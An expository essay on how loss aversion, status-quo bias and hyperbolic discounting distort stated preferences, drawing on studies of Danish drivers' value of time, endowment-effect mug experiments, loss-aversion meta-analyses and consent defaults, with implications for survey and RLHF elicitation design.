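# How loss aversion, status-quo bias and hyperbolic discounting distort stated preferences, and whether the distortion can be corrected

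## What preference elicitation is and when its answers are reliable

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what people want so that an institution or a machine can act on it. One way is to ask them explicitly for a rating, a choice between two options, a price or a setting in a menu. The other is to infer what they want from their behaviour, as when a company treats an hour of watching as a sign of liking. Economists call the answer to an explicit question a stated preference. *A critical appraisal of the use of simple time-money trade-offs* (Hess, Daly and Börjesson, 2020) describes how governments in northern Europe put hypothetical choices to travellers, derive from them what an hour of travel is worth, and use the figure to judge new roads and railways. Developers of language models also use stated preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people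 score or compare a model's replies and the developers then train the model towards replies that would score well.

People's answers depend on how the question is asked. Suppose a travel assistant has to learn what an hour of driving is worth to its user. It can ask whether she would pay 5 kroner more than her usual trip costs to arrive ten minutes sooner. It can also ask whether she would arrive ten minutes later if the trip cost 5 kroner less. Both questions set ten minutes against 5 kroner, a rate of 30 kroner an hour. If her hour has a single value, she should accept only the first offer if that value is above 30 kroner and only the second if it is below.

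Many people would refuse both of the assistant's offers. De Borger and Fosgerau (2008), in *Discrete choices and the trade-off between money and time*, analysed 16,559 hypothetical choices by 2,131 Danish car drivers, each based on a trip the driver had recently made. The median driver would pay 8.7 kroner to save an hour and wanted 38.4 kroner to lose one. A user with those values would refuse the first offer, which implies that her hour is worth less than 30 kroner, and the second, which implies that it is worth more.

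The two questions differ in their reference point, the outcome from which a person counts gains and losses. A driver asked to pay for a faster trip counts the time saved as a gain, while a driver offered money for a slower trip counts the extra time as a loss. When De Borger and Fosgerau had drivers choose between two improvements on a recent trip, one faster and one cheaper, the median value of an hour was 14.6 kroner, compared with 24.9 kroner when the choice was between two deteriorations. Standard economic theory allows for a small gap between buying and selling prices, since being paid leaves a person slightly richer than paying does, but De Borger and Fosgerau think this is highly unlikely to explain a more than fourfold gap.

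### The formats and what they take for granted

Behind all these questions stands the idea of utility: a number for each outcome, such that of any two outcomes the person prefers the one with the higher number. For the driver a very simple version would be

U = −(c + w·t),

where c is the cost of the trip, t its length in hours and w the value of an hour. Paying 5 kroner to save a sixth of an hour raises U exactly when w is above 30. The person asking never observes w and has to work back to it from the answers. For that, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, distinguish choice tasks, where a person picks one of two options, from valuation tasks, where the person states the number that would make two options equally good.

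A pairwise comparison is a choice task in which a person picks one of two options. Building a ranking from these choices assumes that someone who chooses A over B and B over C will also choose A over C. If they choose C over A instead, the three choices form a circular triad. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of map label placement, scores each participant with a coefficient that equals 1 when there are no circular triads and falls towards 0 as their number increases. It lists incompetence, inattention and overly similar options as possible causes. Circular triads caused by similar options are fairly harmless, since almost any order of near-identical options would serve the person about as well.

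A short comparison also leaves out details, and the analyst has to assume that respondents don't fill them in with guesses. Respondents are usually told to treat everything unstated as equal, but Hess and colleagues doubt that they always do. For example, a driver may guess that the faster route is more prone to accidents and jams, and rate it lower for that reason. The analyst then mistakes a dislike of unreliable roads for a low value of time.

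Ranking requires a person to order all the options at once, which presumes that they can keep them all in mind. It doesn't show how strongly they prefer one option to the next. Ratings on a scale can show this, but only if the person uses the scale consistently from one item to the next. Averaging several people's ratings also requires that they all understand the scale the same way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

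People seem to find it harder to assign numbers to options than to rank them. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023) compared formats for voting on how to spend a public budget, then tested whether voters could recall simple facts about the task. On average, 58 of the roughly 75 people in each version of the experiment passed. Those who had ranked projects passed most often, and those who had distributed points among them passed least often. The test checked attention and comprehension, so it is more direct evidence of how demanding a format is than of how accurately the answers reflect people's preferences.

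In a pricing task, people value something in money. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to get it, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. Treating either one as *the* value assumes that it doesn't matter whether the person is buying or selling, and the results from the Danish drivers contradict that.

When outcomes are uncertain, researchers often ask for equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds as good as a gamble. Someone who says 12 euros for an even chance of 30 euros or nothing should prefer a sure 14 euros to that gamble. For a probability equivalent, researchers fix the sure amount and ask what chance of winning would make the gamble equally good. If a person finds a sure 14 euros as good as a 60 per cent chance of 30 euros, and the utility of nothing is 0 and that of 30 euros is 1, then the utility of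 14 euros is 0.6. This conclusion depends on the strong assumption that the person gives a 60 per cent chance a weight of exactly 0.6.

Few people have such numbers ready, so a price list breaks the task into easy choices. Each row offers the same gamble against a sure amount, which starts at 10 euros and rises by 1 euro per row. A person who takes the gamble up to the 12-euro row and the sure money from 13 euros on has a certainty equivalent between 12 and 13 euros. The analyst assumes that people switch only once and treat each row as they would treat the same choice on its own. But in the experiments that O'Donoghue and colleagues review, people commonly took the safe option more often when the choice stood alone than when it was a row in a list.

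### Three biases

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Someone who finds twenty euros in the morning and loses twenty in the afternoon has as much money as before, but may well end the day annoyed. The symbol λ stands for the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain. If satisfaction is otherwise proportional to money, a person with λ = 2 would need to find forty euros to make up for losing twenty.

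*Status-quo bias* is the tendency to favour an option because it is the current state of affairs or the default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. For example, a customer may stay for years on a phone tariff that she would not pick from the full list today. If she says in a survey that she is content with it, that may be more because it is her current tariff than because she likes its terms.

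Discounting an outcome means valuing it less because it comes later. In *hyperbolic discounting*, a person does this more steeply, per unit of time, over the near future than over the far future. For example, a man sets his alarm on Sunday evening for six to run before work, but at six he prefers to stay in bed. If he discounted both options at the same constant rate, he would not change his preference just because the morning was closer. His answer to how much he wants to exercise therefore depends on when he is asked.

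### Why asking again does not remove a bias

Loss aversion, status-quo bias and hyperbolic discounting cause systematic bias, which is error in the same direction each time. Response noise is error that varies from one answer to the next, for example because of a lapse of attention or a passing mood. Researchers dispute whether people have a true value that their answers can miss, but assuming one for now makes the arithmetic easiest.

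Let the driver's hour be worth 20 kroner. The question about paying pulls her answers down by 10, and on top of that they scatter with a standard deviation of 6. Over four weeks she answers 4, 15, 8 and 13. The average is 10. Her ups and downs have cancelled and the pull has stayed where it was. In general, if b is the bias, σ the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of independent answers, the typical error of the average is

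√(b² + σ²/n).

The typical error is 11.7 kroner with one answer, 10.4 with four, and still just above 10 with thirty-six. Meanwhile, the scatter of the average shrinks from 6 kroner to 1, so the assistant becomes more confident in a wrong number. Asking more people doesn't help either if they are all biased in the same direction. Asking the question about selling would at least show that something is wrong.

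Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, point out that learning systems that infer people's goals from their behaviour commonly treat every departure from the best choice as random error. Such a system may infer that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit wants to smoke. Even errors that look careless can be systematic. De Borger and Fosgerau also gave each driver a choice in which one option was both faster and cheaper. Some drivers took the worse one, and the share of these mistakes varied with the reference point in a way that fits their model of gains and losses.

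### Three tests of an answer

A reliable answer stays the same when someone repeats the question or changes its format, and it matches what the person later chooses or is satisfied with.

The easiest way to test whether a stated preference is reliable is to ask for it again, and some answers change a lot. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of conversations with language models, for cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs, about one in five, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave an identical exchange of hellos 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to see what opinion about a greeting would produce those scores, and the authors class them as a non-attitude, an answer that someone gives just because they were asked. The authors picked out the extreme cases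 for their inconsistency, so the one-in-five rate is a better guide to how common the problem is.

Changing the format of a question is a harder test of whether an answer is reliable. In a second collection, PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's harmfulness ratings for requests that meant the same but were worded differently. About 17 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. The percentage is rough because there were only three sets of equivalent requests, and the researchers themselves judged them equivalent.

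People can fail this test even when their preferences have not changed, because their answers are noisy. For example, a hundred people might all value the gamble on 30 euros at 15 euros and be offered a sure 14 euros instead. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 euros when they choose and 10 euros when they name a value, which is the harder task, about 31 of them will choose the sure money, while about 46 will name a value below 14 euros and so appear to prefer it. O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined 323 published experiments with this possibility in mind and found most of them compatible with stable preferences, although researchers had long read such gaps as evidence against stability.

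However, noise probably does not explain everything. *Preference Uncertainty* (Shi, 2025) studied the classic preference reversal, in which people choose a likely small prize (a 70 per cent chance of 24 yuan) over an unlikely large one (a 25 per cent chance of 80 yuan) but put a higher price on the second. Shi estimated how randomly her subjects answered, used that estimate to simulate the experiment a million times, and concluded that randomness alone could not produce the pattern. O'Donoghue and colleagues also reject stable preferences in most cases when they link each person's choices to that person's valuations and assume normally distributed noise. But they find no overall direction, since choosing made people look more cautious than valuing did in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half.

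The third test is whether stated preferences match actual behaviour. On two motorways in southern California, drivers can pay a toll to use a faster lane. *Valuing Time and Reliability* (Brownstone and Small, 2004) compares what drivers there did with what they said in surveys. Estimates from actual lane choices mostly put the median value of an hour of travel time saved between 20 and 40 dollars. In the two studies that drew both kinds of data from the same or overlapping groups of drivers, the stated value was about half the value implied by behaviour. These drivers knew the lanes, so unfamiliarity does not obviously explain the gap.

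Behaviour is also an imperfect test of what a person wants, as the smoker shows, and some researchers prefer to ask whether people are satisfied in retrospect. In a paper by Lyngs and colleagues, written mostly as an invented boardroom debate, one character objects that regret is a poor guide too, because nobody knows how much they would have regretted the other choice. When a stated preference and a later choice disagree, at least one of them doesn't reflect what the person wants, but the mismatch doesn't show which.

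An answer can pass the repetition test and still fail this one. The driver who said 10 kroner every week would be consistent but wrong by 10 kroner. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent ratings, but they won't show a developer which replies comfort people. *Measuring time and risk preferences* tested for this pattern directly and found it. Its choice tasks for patience and attitude to risk gave results that were highly reliable and remarkably stable over time. Those results correlated well with the financial decisions that people reported, but were largely uncorrelated with their decisions outside finance.

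## Asking about gains and losses

The median Danish driver wanted more than four times as much money to lose an hour as he or she would pay to save one. Prospect theory, a model of choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, accounts for gaps of this kind with a value function that has a kink at the reference point. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, write the function as

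v(x) = x^ρ if x ≥ 0, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ if x < 0,

where x is the amount of money gained or lost. The exponent ρ describes how fast the value of extra money tails off: with ρ below 1, a second ten dollars adds less than the first. λ multiplies losses only. If ρ is 1, the function is a pair of straight lines that meet at zero, and the line for losses is λ times as steep as the line for gains.

A single coin toss is enough to put a bound on λ. Suppose heads wins 10 dollars, tails loses 12, and a person can also decline and get nothing. With ρ = 1 the toss is worth

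½·10 − ½·λ·12 = 5 − 6λ,

which is above zero only if λ is below 10/12, or about 0.83. Someone who takes the toss therefore weighs a loss less heavily than an equal gain. Curvature barely moves the bound: with ρ = 0.88, the figure Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1992, it rises to 0.85. The full theory also lets people distort probabilities, but with a fair coin the distortion cancels as long as it is the same for gains and losses.

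A person who is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of gaining G or losing L has λ = G/L. To measure λ, a questionnaire needs gambles that mix gains with losses, because in a choice between pure losses λ multiplies both sides and cancels. It can detect a λ below 1 only if some gambles have L larger than G and so lose money on average. Many questionnaires leave such gambles out.

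### Buying, selling and choosing

The reference point in a question is usually implicit. A car maker can ask how much extra a customer would pay to add a navigation system, or how much cheaper the car would have to be before she gave the system up. Her reference point is the car without the system in the first wording and the car with it in the second.

The value function predicts that loss aversion will raise selling prices and lower buying prices. Suppose a mug is worth 3 dollars to someone who can take home either the mug or cash. If she already owns the mug, parting with it is a loss, and with λ = 2 she will ask 6 dollars for it. If she has to buy it, the money is the loss, and she will pay only 1.50 dollars.

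Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, ran this comparison with real mugs. They gave Cornell University mugs, which cost 6 dollars at the campus bookstore, to every second student in a class of 44 and let owners and non-owners trade. Because seating decided who got a mug, the two groups should have valued the mugs alike on average, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Over four rounds the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted 5.25 dollars for a mug, while the median non-owner offered 2.75 in the first round and 2.25 after that.

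The same students had just traded tokens, each of which the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum. They made 12, 11 and 10 trades in those rounds, compared with a theoretical prediction of 11 per round. The rules and forms were the same, so if confusion or a habit of haggling caused the mug result, it should have disrupted the token trading too.

Some early readers of the paper suspected that the students had misstated their values to move the market price. Kahneman and colleagues therefore asked 59 other students to fill in their forms before a random draw set the price. Nobody can gain by exaggerating under this rule. If an owner would accept 4 dollars but writes 6, and the draw is 5, she keeps a mug she would rather have sold. The median selling price was 5.75 dollars and the median buying price was 2.25.

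A further experiment separated reluctance to sell from reluctance to pay by adding a group of choosers, who said at each price whether they would rather receive the mug or the money. The median values were 7.12 dollars for sellers, 3.12 for choosers and 2.87 for buyers. Sellers and choosers both ended up with either a mug or cash, so differences in wealth cannot explain why sellers asked more than twice as much. Because choosers and buyers gave similar values, Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people minded giving up the mug much more than spending the money. A repeat with price tags left on the mugs supports that conclusion less well, because buyers there were reluctant to pay. The medians were 7.00 dollars for sellers, 3.50 for choosers and 2.00 for buyers.

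The effect also appears without money. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment by Knetsch (1989) in which one class of students started with mugs and another with bars of Swiss chocolate, and all could swap. Of those who started with the mug, 89 per cent kept it, while 10 per cent of those who started with the chocolate swapped it for the mug. In a third class, where students owned neither and chose between them, 56 per cent took the mug. Economists call this tendency to favour what one already owns the endowment effect.

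The gap between the two prices varies widely from good to good. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, pooled studies that had elicited both prices for the same thing. Willingness to accept averaged 3.28 times willingness to pay, and 6.23 times for environmental goods. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods and goods without a market. It was also smaller where people had experience of valuing the good and where the procedure gave them a reason to answer honestly. More recent studies report smaller gaps too, and changes in their design explain only part of the decline.

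### Whether training removes the gap

Kahneman and colleagues interpreted the gap as a fact about preferences. In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) argue instead that the gap in the mug experiments came from people misunderstanding the pricing procedure. In an experiment published in 2005, they trained subjects in the random-price rule, with 14 paid practice rounds of pricing lotteries. There was no gap when these subjects priced mugs.

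Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the experiment and also found no gap for mugs. But they pointed out that the lottery rounds, which the 2005 paper had not reported in detail, showed a large and persistent gap under the same procedure. Their own lottery data showed one too. If misunderstanding causes the gap and training removes misunderstanding, one would expect training to eliminate the gap for lotteries as well as mugs.

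Plott and Zeiler reply that the lottery rounds were the training, so no training came before them. They add that some of the lottery prices were plainly irrational, and that sellers and buyers seemed to hold different beliefs about how the lotteries would turn out, so they may not have been pricing the same good. They also deny that they claimed their procedure removes gaps in general. This is a reasonable defence of the mug result, but it means giving up the broader hope that training makes buying and selling prices agree for any good.

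Even the mug result failed to replicate when Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) tested it again in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*. *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary* tests more directly whether misunderstanding explains the gap. Its experiment identified which subjects understood why honest answers were in their interest in a random-price list, and it concludes that a gap can arise without the misunderstanding. Procedure clearly matters, since the gap shrinks under some instructions and not others, but no known procedure removes it reliably. Even if 14 paid practice rounds did, few online questionnaires could afford them.

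### Which option stays fixed

Plott and Zeiler also objected that in mug experiments, a mug from the experimenter can feel like a present, and people don't like to sell presents. Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, avoided the problem by having nobody own, buy or sell anything. He gave 136 students in San Diego neutrally worded choices between gambles and sure amounts. Half gave certainty equivalents, with the gamble fixed, and the other half gave probability equivalents, with the sure amount fixed.

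Expected utility theory predicts that people will show the same attitude to risk in both formats, and so does prospect theory if the reference point does not change. In Sprenger's data, the students who saw fixed gambles valued them at close to the average payout. Those who saw fixed sums were three to four times as likely to show risk aversion, even after Sprenger controlled for numeracy, cognitive ability and self-reported attitude to risk. He found the same pattern among 76 further subjects who each answered in both formats.

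His explanation draws on a theory by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which the reference point is whatever a person expects to get, and this may itself be a gamble. Sprenger suggests that the fixed option, which his subjects always saw first, becomes the expectation. The earlier gamble on 30 euros or nothing shows what follows. In the theory, a person's satisfaction is the money she receives, plus any gain relative to the reference point, minus λ times any loss. If a sure 14 euros is the fixed option, a gamble with chance q of winning is worth

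q·[30 + (30 − 14)] + (1 − q)·[0 − λ·14],

and she is indifferent when this equals 14. With λ = 1 that happens at q = 0.47, where the gamble pays 14 euros on average. With λ = 2 she holds out for 0.57, because losing now means falling 14 euros short of what she expected.

Alternatively, the question can fix the chance of winning 30 euros at 57 per cent and vary the sure amount. The sure money is then a loss compared with winning 30 euros and a gain compared with winning nothing. Keeping the gamble also exposes her to disappointment and relief. At 17 euros, the gamble's average payout, the expected gains and losses are the same for both options, so λ cancels and she is indifferent. She therefore values the same 57 per cent chance at 14 euros in one format and 17 in the other. An analyst who took her probability equivalent at face value would conclude that she is cautious about risk in general,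 when in this model she only dislikes falling below an amount that the question led her to expect.

The theory alone does not make the fixed option the reference point. One version, in which people correctly foresee what they will choose, predicts no difference between the formats, and Sprenger's results count against it. His reading is plausible, but it means that a detail as small as which column of a table stays constant can change a person's measured attitude to risk.

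### How large loss aversion is

For decades many economists put λ at 2.25, a median that Tversky and Kahneman obtained in 1992 from the unpaid choices of 25 graduate students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. A 2021 version of the analysis also reported that the median of the estimates was 1.69 and that about 94 per cent of them were above 1.

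Means of λ tend to be high partly because λ is a ratio. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, give the example of one person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and another who does the reverse (λ = 0.5). These tendencies are equal and opposite, so a fair summary would be 1, but the mean is 1.25.

Other ways of pooling the evidence produce smaller estimates. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014), whose work Brown and colleagues review, looked only at consumers' choices between brands and put λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles on mixed gambles and got 1.31. Zeif and Yechiam report that only six of the 19 estimates in that analysis showed significant loss aversion. Analysing every study the same way removes one source of inflated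 figures, but 19 estimates are few, and the gambles were still those used in the original studies.

Chapman and colleagues used different gambles and different participants. They offered 1,000 people representative of the US population a coin toss in which they would win 10 dollars or lose 12, and 60 per cent accepted. Among 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh, 28 per cent accepted. The economists they asked to predict the results guessed an average of 31 per cent for the students, which was close, but 30 per cent for the public, which was half the actual share.

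Chapman and colleagues then estimated λ for each person with an adaptive questionnaire, which bases each question on the person's earlier answers. Theirs included several gambles that lose money on average. In three representative surveys, 57, 47 and 55 per cent of people were loss tolerant, meaning that their λ was below 1. The shares in the corresponding student groups were 32, 22 and 16 per cent. The average across eleven earlier studies, most of them in laboratories, was 33 per cent.

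A general taste for gambling doesn't explain the result. When no loss was possible, only 39 per cent of the public preferred a 50 per cent chance of winning 15 dollars to a sure 5.90, compared with 49 per cent of the students. So the public was more cautious than the students about gains, though more willing to risk losses. A model in which participants took account of the limit on their losses in the study fitted the choices very poorly, which is evidence against the explanation that people took more risks because researchers had just given them the money. Loss-tolerant people were also more likely to have gambled recently and held more of their wealth in shares, so the measure seems to capture a tendency that exists outside the survey.

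A loss in a paid experiment may not feel like a loss. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, which reports 100 choices per subject over gains, losses and mixtures of the two, found that people behaved as if they were judging the net payment rather than the loss. Their reference point would then differ from the zero that the usual formula assumes. Chapman and colleagues tried alternative reference points and still found far more loss tolerance than earlier work had.

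### Students and one-sided lists

The older studies found so little loss tolerance partly because many of them relied on students. In the surveys by Chapman and colleagues, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. Only 31 per cent of college graduates under 35, the members of the public who most resembled students, were loss tolerant. A λ estimated from students will therefore be too high for the general population, even if every student answers perfectly.

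The second is the choice of gambles. Chapman and colleagues point to a well-known general population study by von Gaudecker and colleagues (2011), which reported a median λ of 2.38. It offered people 56 lotteries, none with a negative expected value. With a reference point of zero, the study could not have distinguished a loss-tolerant person from a person with λ = 1, because both would have accepted gambles that loss-averse people turned down.

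One-sided lists also make random answers look like loss aversion. Zeif and Yechiam discuss a list of four even-chance gambles, all with a possible gain of 100 dollars and with possible losses of 10, 25, 50 and 100 dollars. Refusing the gamble with the 10-dollar loss implies a λ of at least 10, while accepting all four shows only that λ is no higher than about 1. Careless answers can therefore raise the estimate much more than they can lower it. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that answering at random produces an average λ of 3.47.

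In their experiments, putting the list in order raised measured loss aversion. In a task with a 6-euro gain, the average λ was 1.59 when the losses rose from row to row and 1.32 when the same gambles came in random order. Zeif and Yechiam suspect that some people treat an ordered list as a multiple-choice exam and look for the best row. In five further studies with 2,001 participants, they spread the losses evenly around the gain (a 6-dollar win against a loss of 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, for example) and shuffled the order. Loss aversion disappeared for small sums, was slight for losses averaging 40 dollars (λ of 1.16) and was clear at 100 dollars (λ of 1.54). The gambles were hypothetical, so these figures describe what people say they would do.

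Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues argue in *Moderating Loss Aversion* that loss aversion is not limited to students or to large sums. Their five samples contained 17,720 people, including more than 3,000 millionaires, and people at every level of knowledge and experience were loss averse on average. This is strong evidence against the idea that only students are loss averse, but weaker evidence about how many people are loss tolerant. For example, the list given to 360 European car buyers paired a gain of 6 euros with losses rising from 2 to 7 euros, so only the last of the six gambles lost money on average.

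The two sides also disagree about who is loss averse. Mrkva and colleagues find less loss aversion among people who know more about the subject, while Chapman and colleagues find more of it among people with high cognitive ability. Both may be right, since knowing about cars is different from doing well on a cognitive test. But noise could produce part of the contrast. People who find a task hard answer more erratically, which looks like loss aversion when most of the gambles are favourable and may look like loss tolerance when many are unfavourable. Chapman and colleagues' result held after they removed the participants least likely to be paying attention, so noise is unlikely to fully explain it. In an elicitation, a λ of 2 is therefore a poor assumption about an individual user, and for roughly half of American adults it would get even the direction of the bias wrong.

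### What a designer can choose

The easiest precaution is neutral wording. The travel assistant can show two trips, one of 40 minutes for 60 kroner and one of 50 minutes for 55 kroner, without calling either one the usual trip or using words such as "give up", "lose" or "extra". This puts the user in the position of the choosers in the mug experiment. It won't remove every reference point. A user who drives the 50-minute route daily will recognise it, and Sprenger got his result even with neutral wording.

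Neutral wording can also be the wrong choice. If a company plans to remove a feature that people already use, the question that matches the decision is what they would need in return. A neutral question would understate the harm if Kahneman and colleagues are right that losing a thing really is worse than not getting it, but if Plott and Zeiler are right, the selling price people give would overstate it. The wording can't settle that dispute, so a designer should at least record whether the question asked people to think of themselves as losing the feature or gaining it.

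Asking people to choose rather than to name a price avoids the roles of buyer and seller and the bargaining habits that may come with them. This helps only if the person doesn't already hold one of the options, as the students with the chocolate did. Price lists bring back some of the problem because one side stays fixed. Presenting each choice separately, in random order, and varying both sides works better. Where the choices involve losses, some should be unfavourable gambles, so that errors can go in either direction. However, each choice yields only a bound, such as λ below 0.83, and narrowing it takes more questions.

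A designer who can't avoid a frame can measure its effect by putting both frames to a subsample. Mrkva and colleagues did this with their car buyers, who valued safety, comfort, fuel economy and navigation once as sellers and once as choosers. They varied the order between people, kept the two sets of questions far apart in the interview, and didn't let people look back at earlier answers. These precautions matter because people who remember their first price may adjust the second to fit. *Effects of study design characteristics on the WTA–WTP disparity* (2005), a meta-analysis, finds smaller gaps when the same people give both prices than when different people do. Randomly giving half of the subsample the buying question and half the selling question avoids this adjustment, but it measures the gap only for the group, not for each person.

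A person's selling price for a mug divided by her buying price may be a poor guide to how she will weigh a loss of time or privacy, so using that ratio as her λ to correct other answers is risky. Mrkva and colleagues compute λ this way for a model car, and they found that several measures of loss aversion varied with age in the same direction. But Zeif and Yechiam found only a weak correlation between the endowment effect and loss aversion in gambles, and the endowment effect appeared even where people showed no loss aversion. A designer who needs to correct answers about time or privacy should therefore ask both the selling and the buying question about time or privacy itself.

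## Asking when there is a default or a current state of affairs

A customer comparing two phone tariffs usually has one of them already, and someone setting up a new phone finds most of the settings filled in. They may choose differently from someone who sees the same options on a list that doesn't mark any of them as the current or default one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured this difference in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), using a questionnaire that 486 students, mostly first-year MBAs, filled in during class.

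In one problem, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Each student saw only one version of the problem. In the neutral version, the inheritance was a sum of money. In the others, much of it was already in one of the four investments, and the text said that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. The municipal bonds were chosen by 32 per cent of students in the neutral version, 47 per cent when the money was already in the bonds, and 21 per cent when it was already in another of the investments.

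Let N be the share of people who pick an option in the neutral version. Across all the choice problems, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated

share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83·N,

share when another option is the status quo = 0.83·N.

Two equally popular options would therefore split 58.5 to 41.5 if one of them were the status quo, and an option that 10 per cent would pick from a neutral list would get 25 per cent if it were the status quo. These figures are consistent with 17 per cent of people keeping whatever they had while the rest ignored the status quo, but also with everyone leaning slightly towards staying.

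Samuelson and Zeckhauser always listed the status quo first but varied the order in the neutral version, so part of the 17 points may come from people favoring the first option listed. The choices were also hypothetical. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with two samples of just over 300 Americans, reports strong support for the bias in three of the four problems it repeated.

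Numerical answers shift too. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had students decide how much water a town should get in a drought. Those told that the previous commissioner had allotted 100,000 acre-feet chose 153,000 on average, while those told 300,000 chose 200,000.

Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, looked for status-quo bias in two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers in both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including their own. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose what they had and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose what they had and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service. A utility that surveyed only one group would badly misjudge the other. But nobody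 had assigned the service at random, and a household that has lived with power cuts for years may own a generator, which makes better service worth less to it.

### Why people stay put

Loss aversion predicts this pattern if people count gains and losses from what they have now. Suppose a cheaper phone tariff would save a customer 5 euros a month but include less data, and the missing data is worth 3 euros to her. She would choose the cheaper tariff from a neutral list. If she already has the tariff with more data and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), the lost data counts as 6 euros and she keeps her tariff. If she had started on the cheaper tariff, she would have kept that too. But loss aversion would not make her refuse a tariff that is better in every respect.

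The effort of changing does give her one. If switching costs her k in time and trouble, she switches only when

G − λ·L > k,

where G is what she gains and L what she loses. Even a pure improvement fails when G is below k. This predicts that the bias will grow with the number of steps needed to leave and disappear when staying takes just as many. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students had to tick a box either way, so the physical effort of changing can't explain their answers, though the mental effort of comparing the options might. Beenstock, Goldin and Haitovsky, in *Response bias in a conjoint analysis of power outages*, estimated resistance to change and loss aversion separately from Israeli households' answers about power cuts, and found both to be pronounced.

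People may also read a default as advice. A new employee who knows little about pensions might reasonably assume that her employer picked a sensible plan. In that case the default's effect should depend on how much she trusts the employer, and it should vanish if she learns that the employer picked the plan by coin toss.

Query theory, which the psychologists Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, explains the bias by the order in which reasons come to mind. According to the theory, people judge what something is worth by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as "why keep it?" and "why change?". The first question brings up more reasons, and those reasons make it harder to recall others. Someone who already has an option starts with the reasons to keep it.

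Johnson, Häubl and Keinan had sellers and buyers list their thoughts as they priced a good. They scored the order of the thoughts from 1, when every reason to value the good came before any reason against, to −1 for the reverse. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When sellers had to list the reasons against first, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared. A survey designer can similarly ask for the case for changing before the case for staying. But this may overcorrect, since one case has to come first and the order can affect the answer.

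Keeping the current option can also be sensible. Switching may involve fees, a new contract or time spent learning to use something new. People also know more about what they already have. When Boonen, Donkers and Schut offered Dutch patients a choice between their own doctor and a hypothetical one with the same listed qualities, patients favoured their own. A doctor who has treated someone for ten years has an advantage that no list of qualities includes. An analyst who attributed all of this to bias would undervalue the familiar option. Switching costs belong in the answer if the person would have to bear them, but not if the question is which tariff a company should give to new customers.

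### How far a default moves an answer

A pre-ticked box is a default that need not match anything the person already has. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 members of an online panel for permission to contact them about more health surveys. When people had to tick a box marked "Notify me" to agree, 48.2 per cent agreed. When they had to tick "Do NOT notify me" to refuse, 96.3 per cent agreed. Ticking the boxes in advance changed agreement to 73.8 per cent for the first wording and 69.2 per cent for the second, so changing the default while keeping the wording the same shifted agreement by about 26 points.

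Their next experiment, with 235 people, replaced the tick box with "Yes" and "No" buttons and added a version with neither selected. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated it with 1,920 people. The percentages who agreed to further contact were:

| Study and wording | Refusal pre-selected | Nothing pre-selected | Consent pre-selected |
|---|---|---|---|
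| Johnson and colleagues, "Notify me" | 59.9 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| Johnson and colleagues, "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2 | 70.8 | 76.9 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, "Notify me" | 88.6 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, "Do NOT notify me" | 33.6 | 25.3 | 27.6 |

In the larger study, the default made no overall difference, but the wording made a difference of more than 60 points. Much of the wording effect probably came from misreading. Just above the buttons, the survey asked whether people were interested in hearing about more surveys. Anyone who was interested and clicked "Yes" under "Do NOT notify me" counted as refusing. Most people clicked "Yes" under both wordings. When the researchers offered information about organ donation instead, most people clicked "No" under both, and measured consent was higher with the negative wording. These people seem to have answered the question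 above the buttons and overlooked the "NOT".

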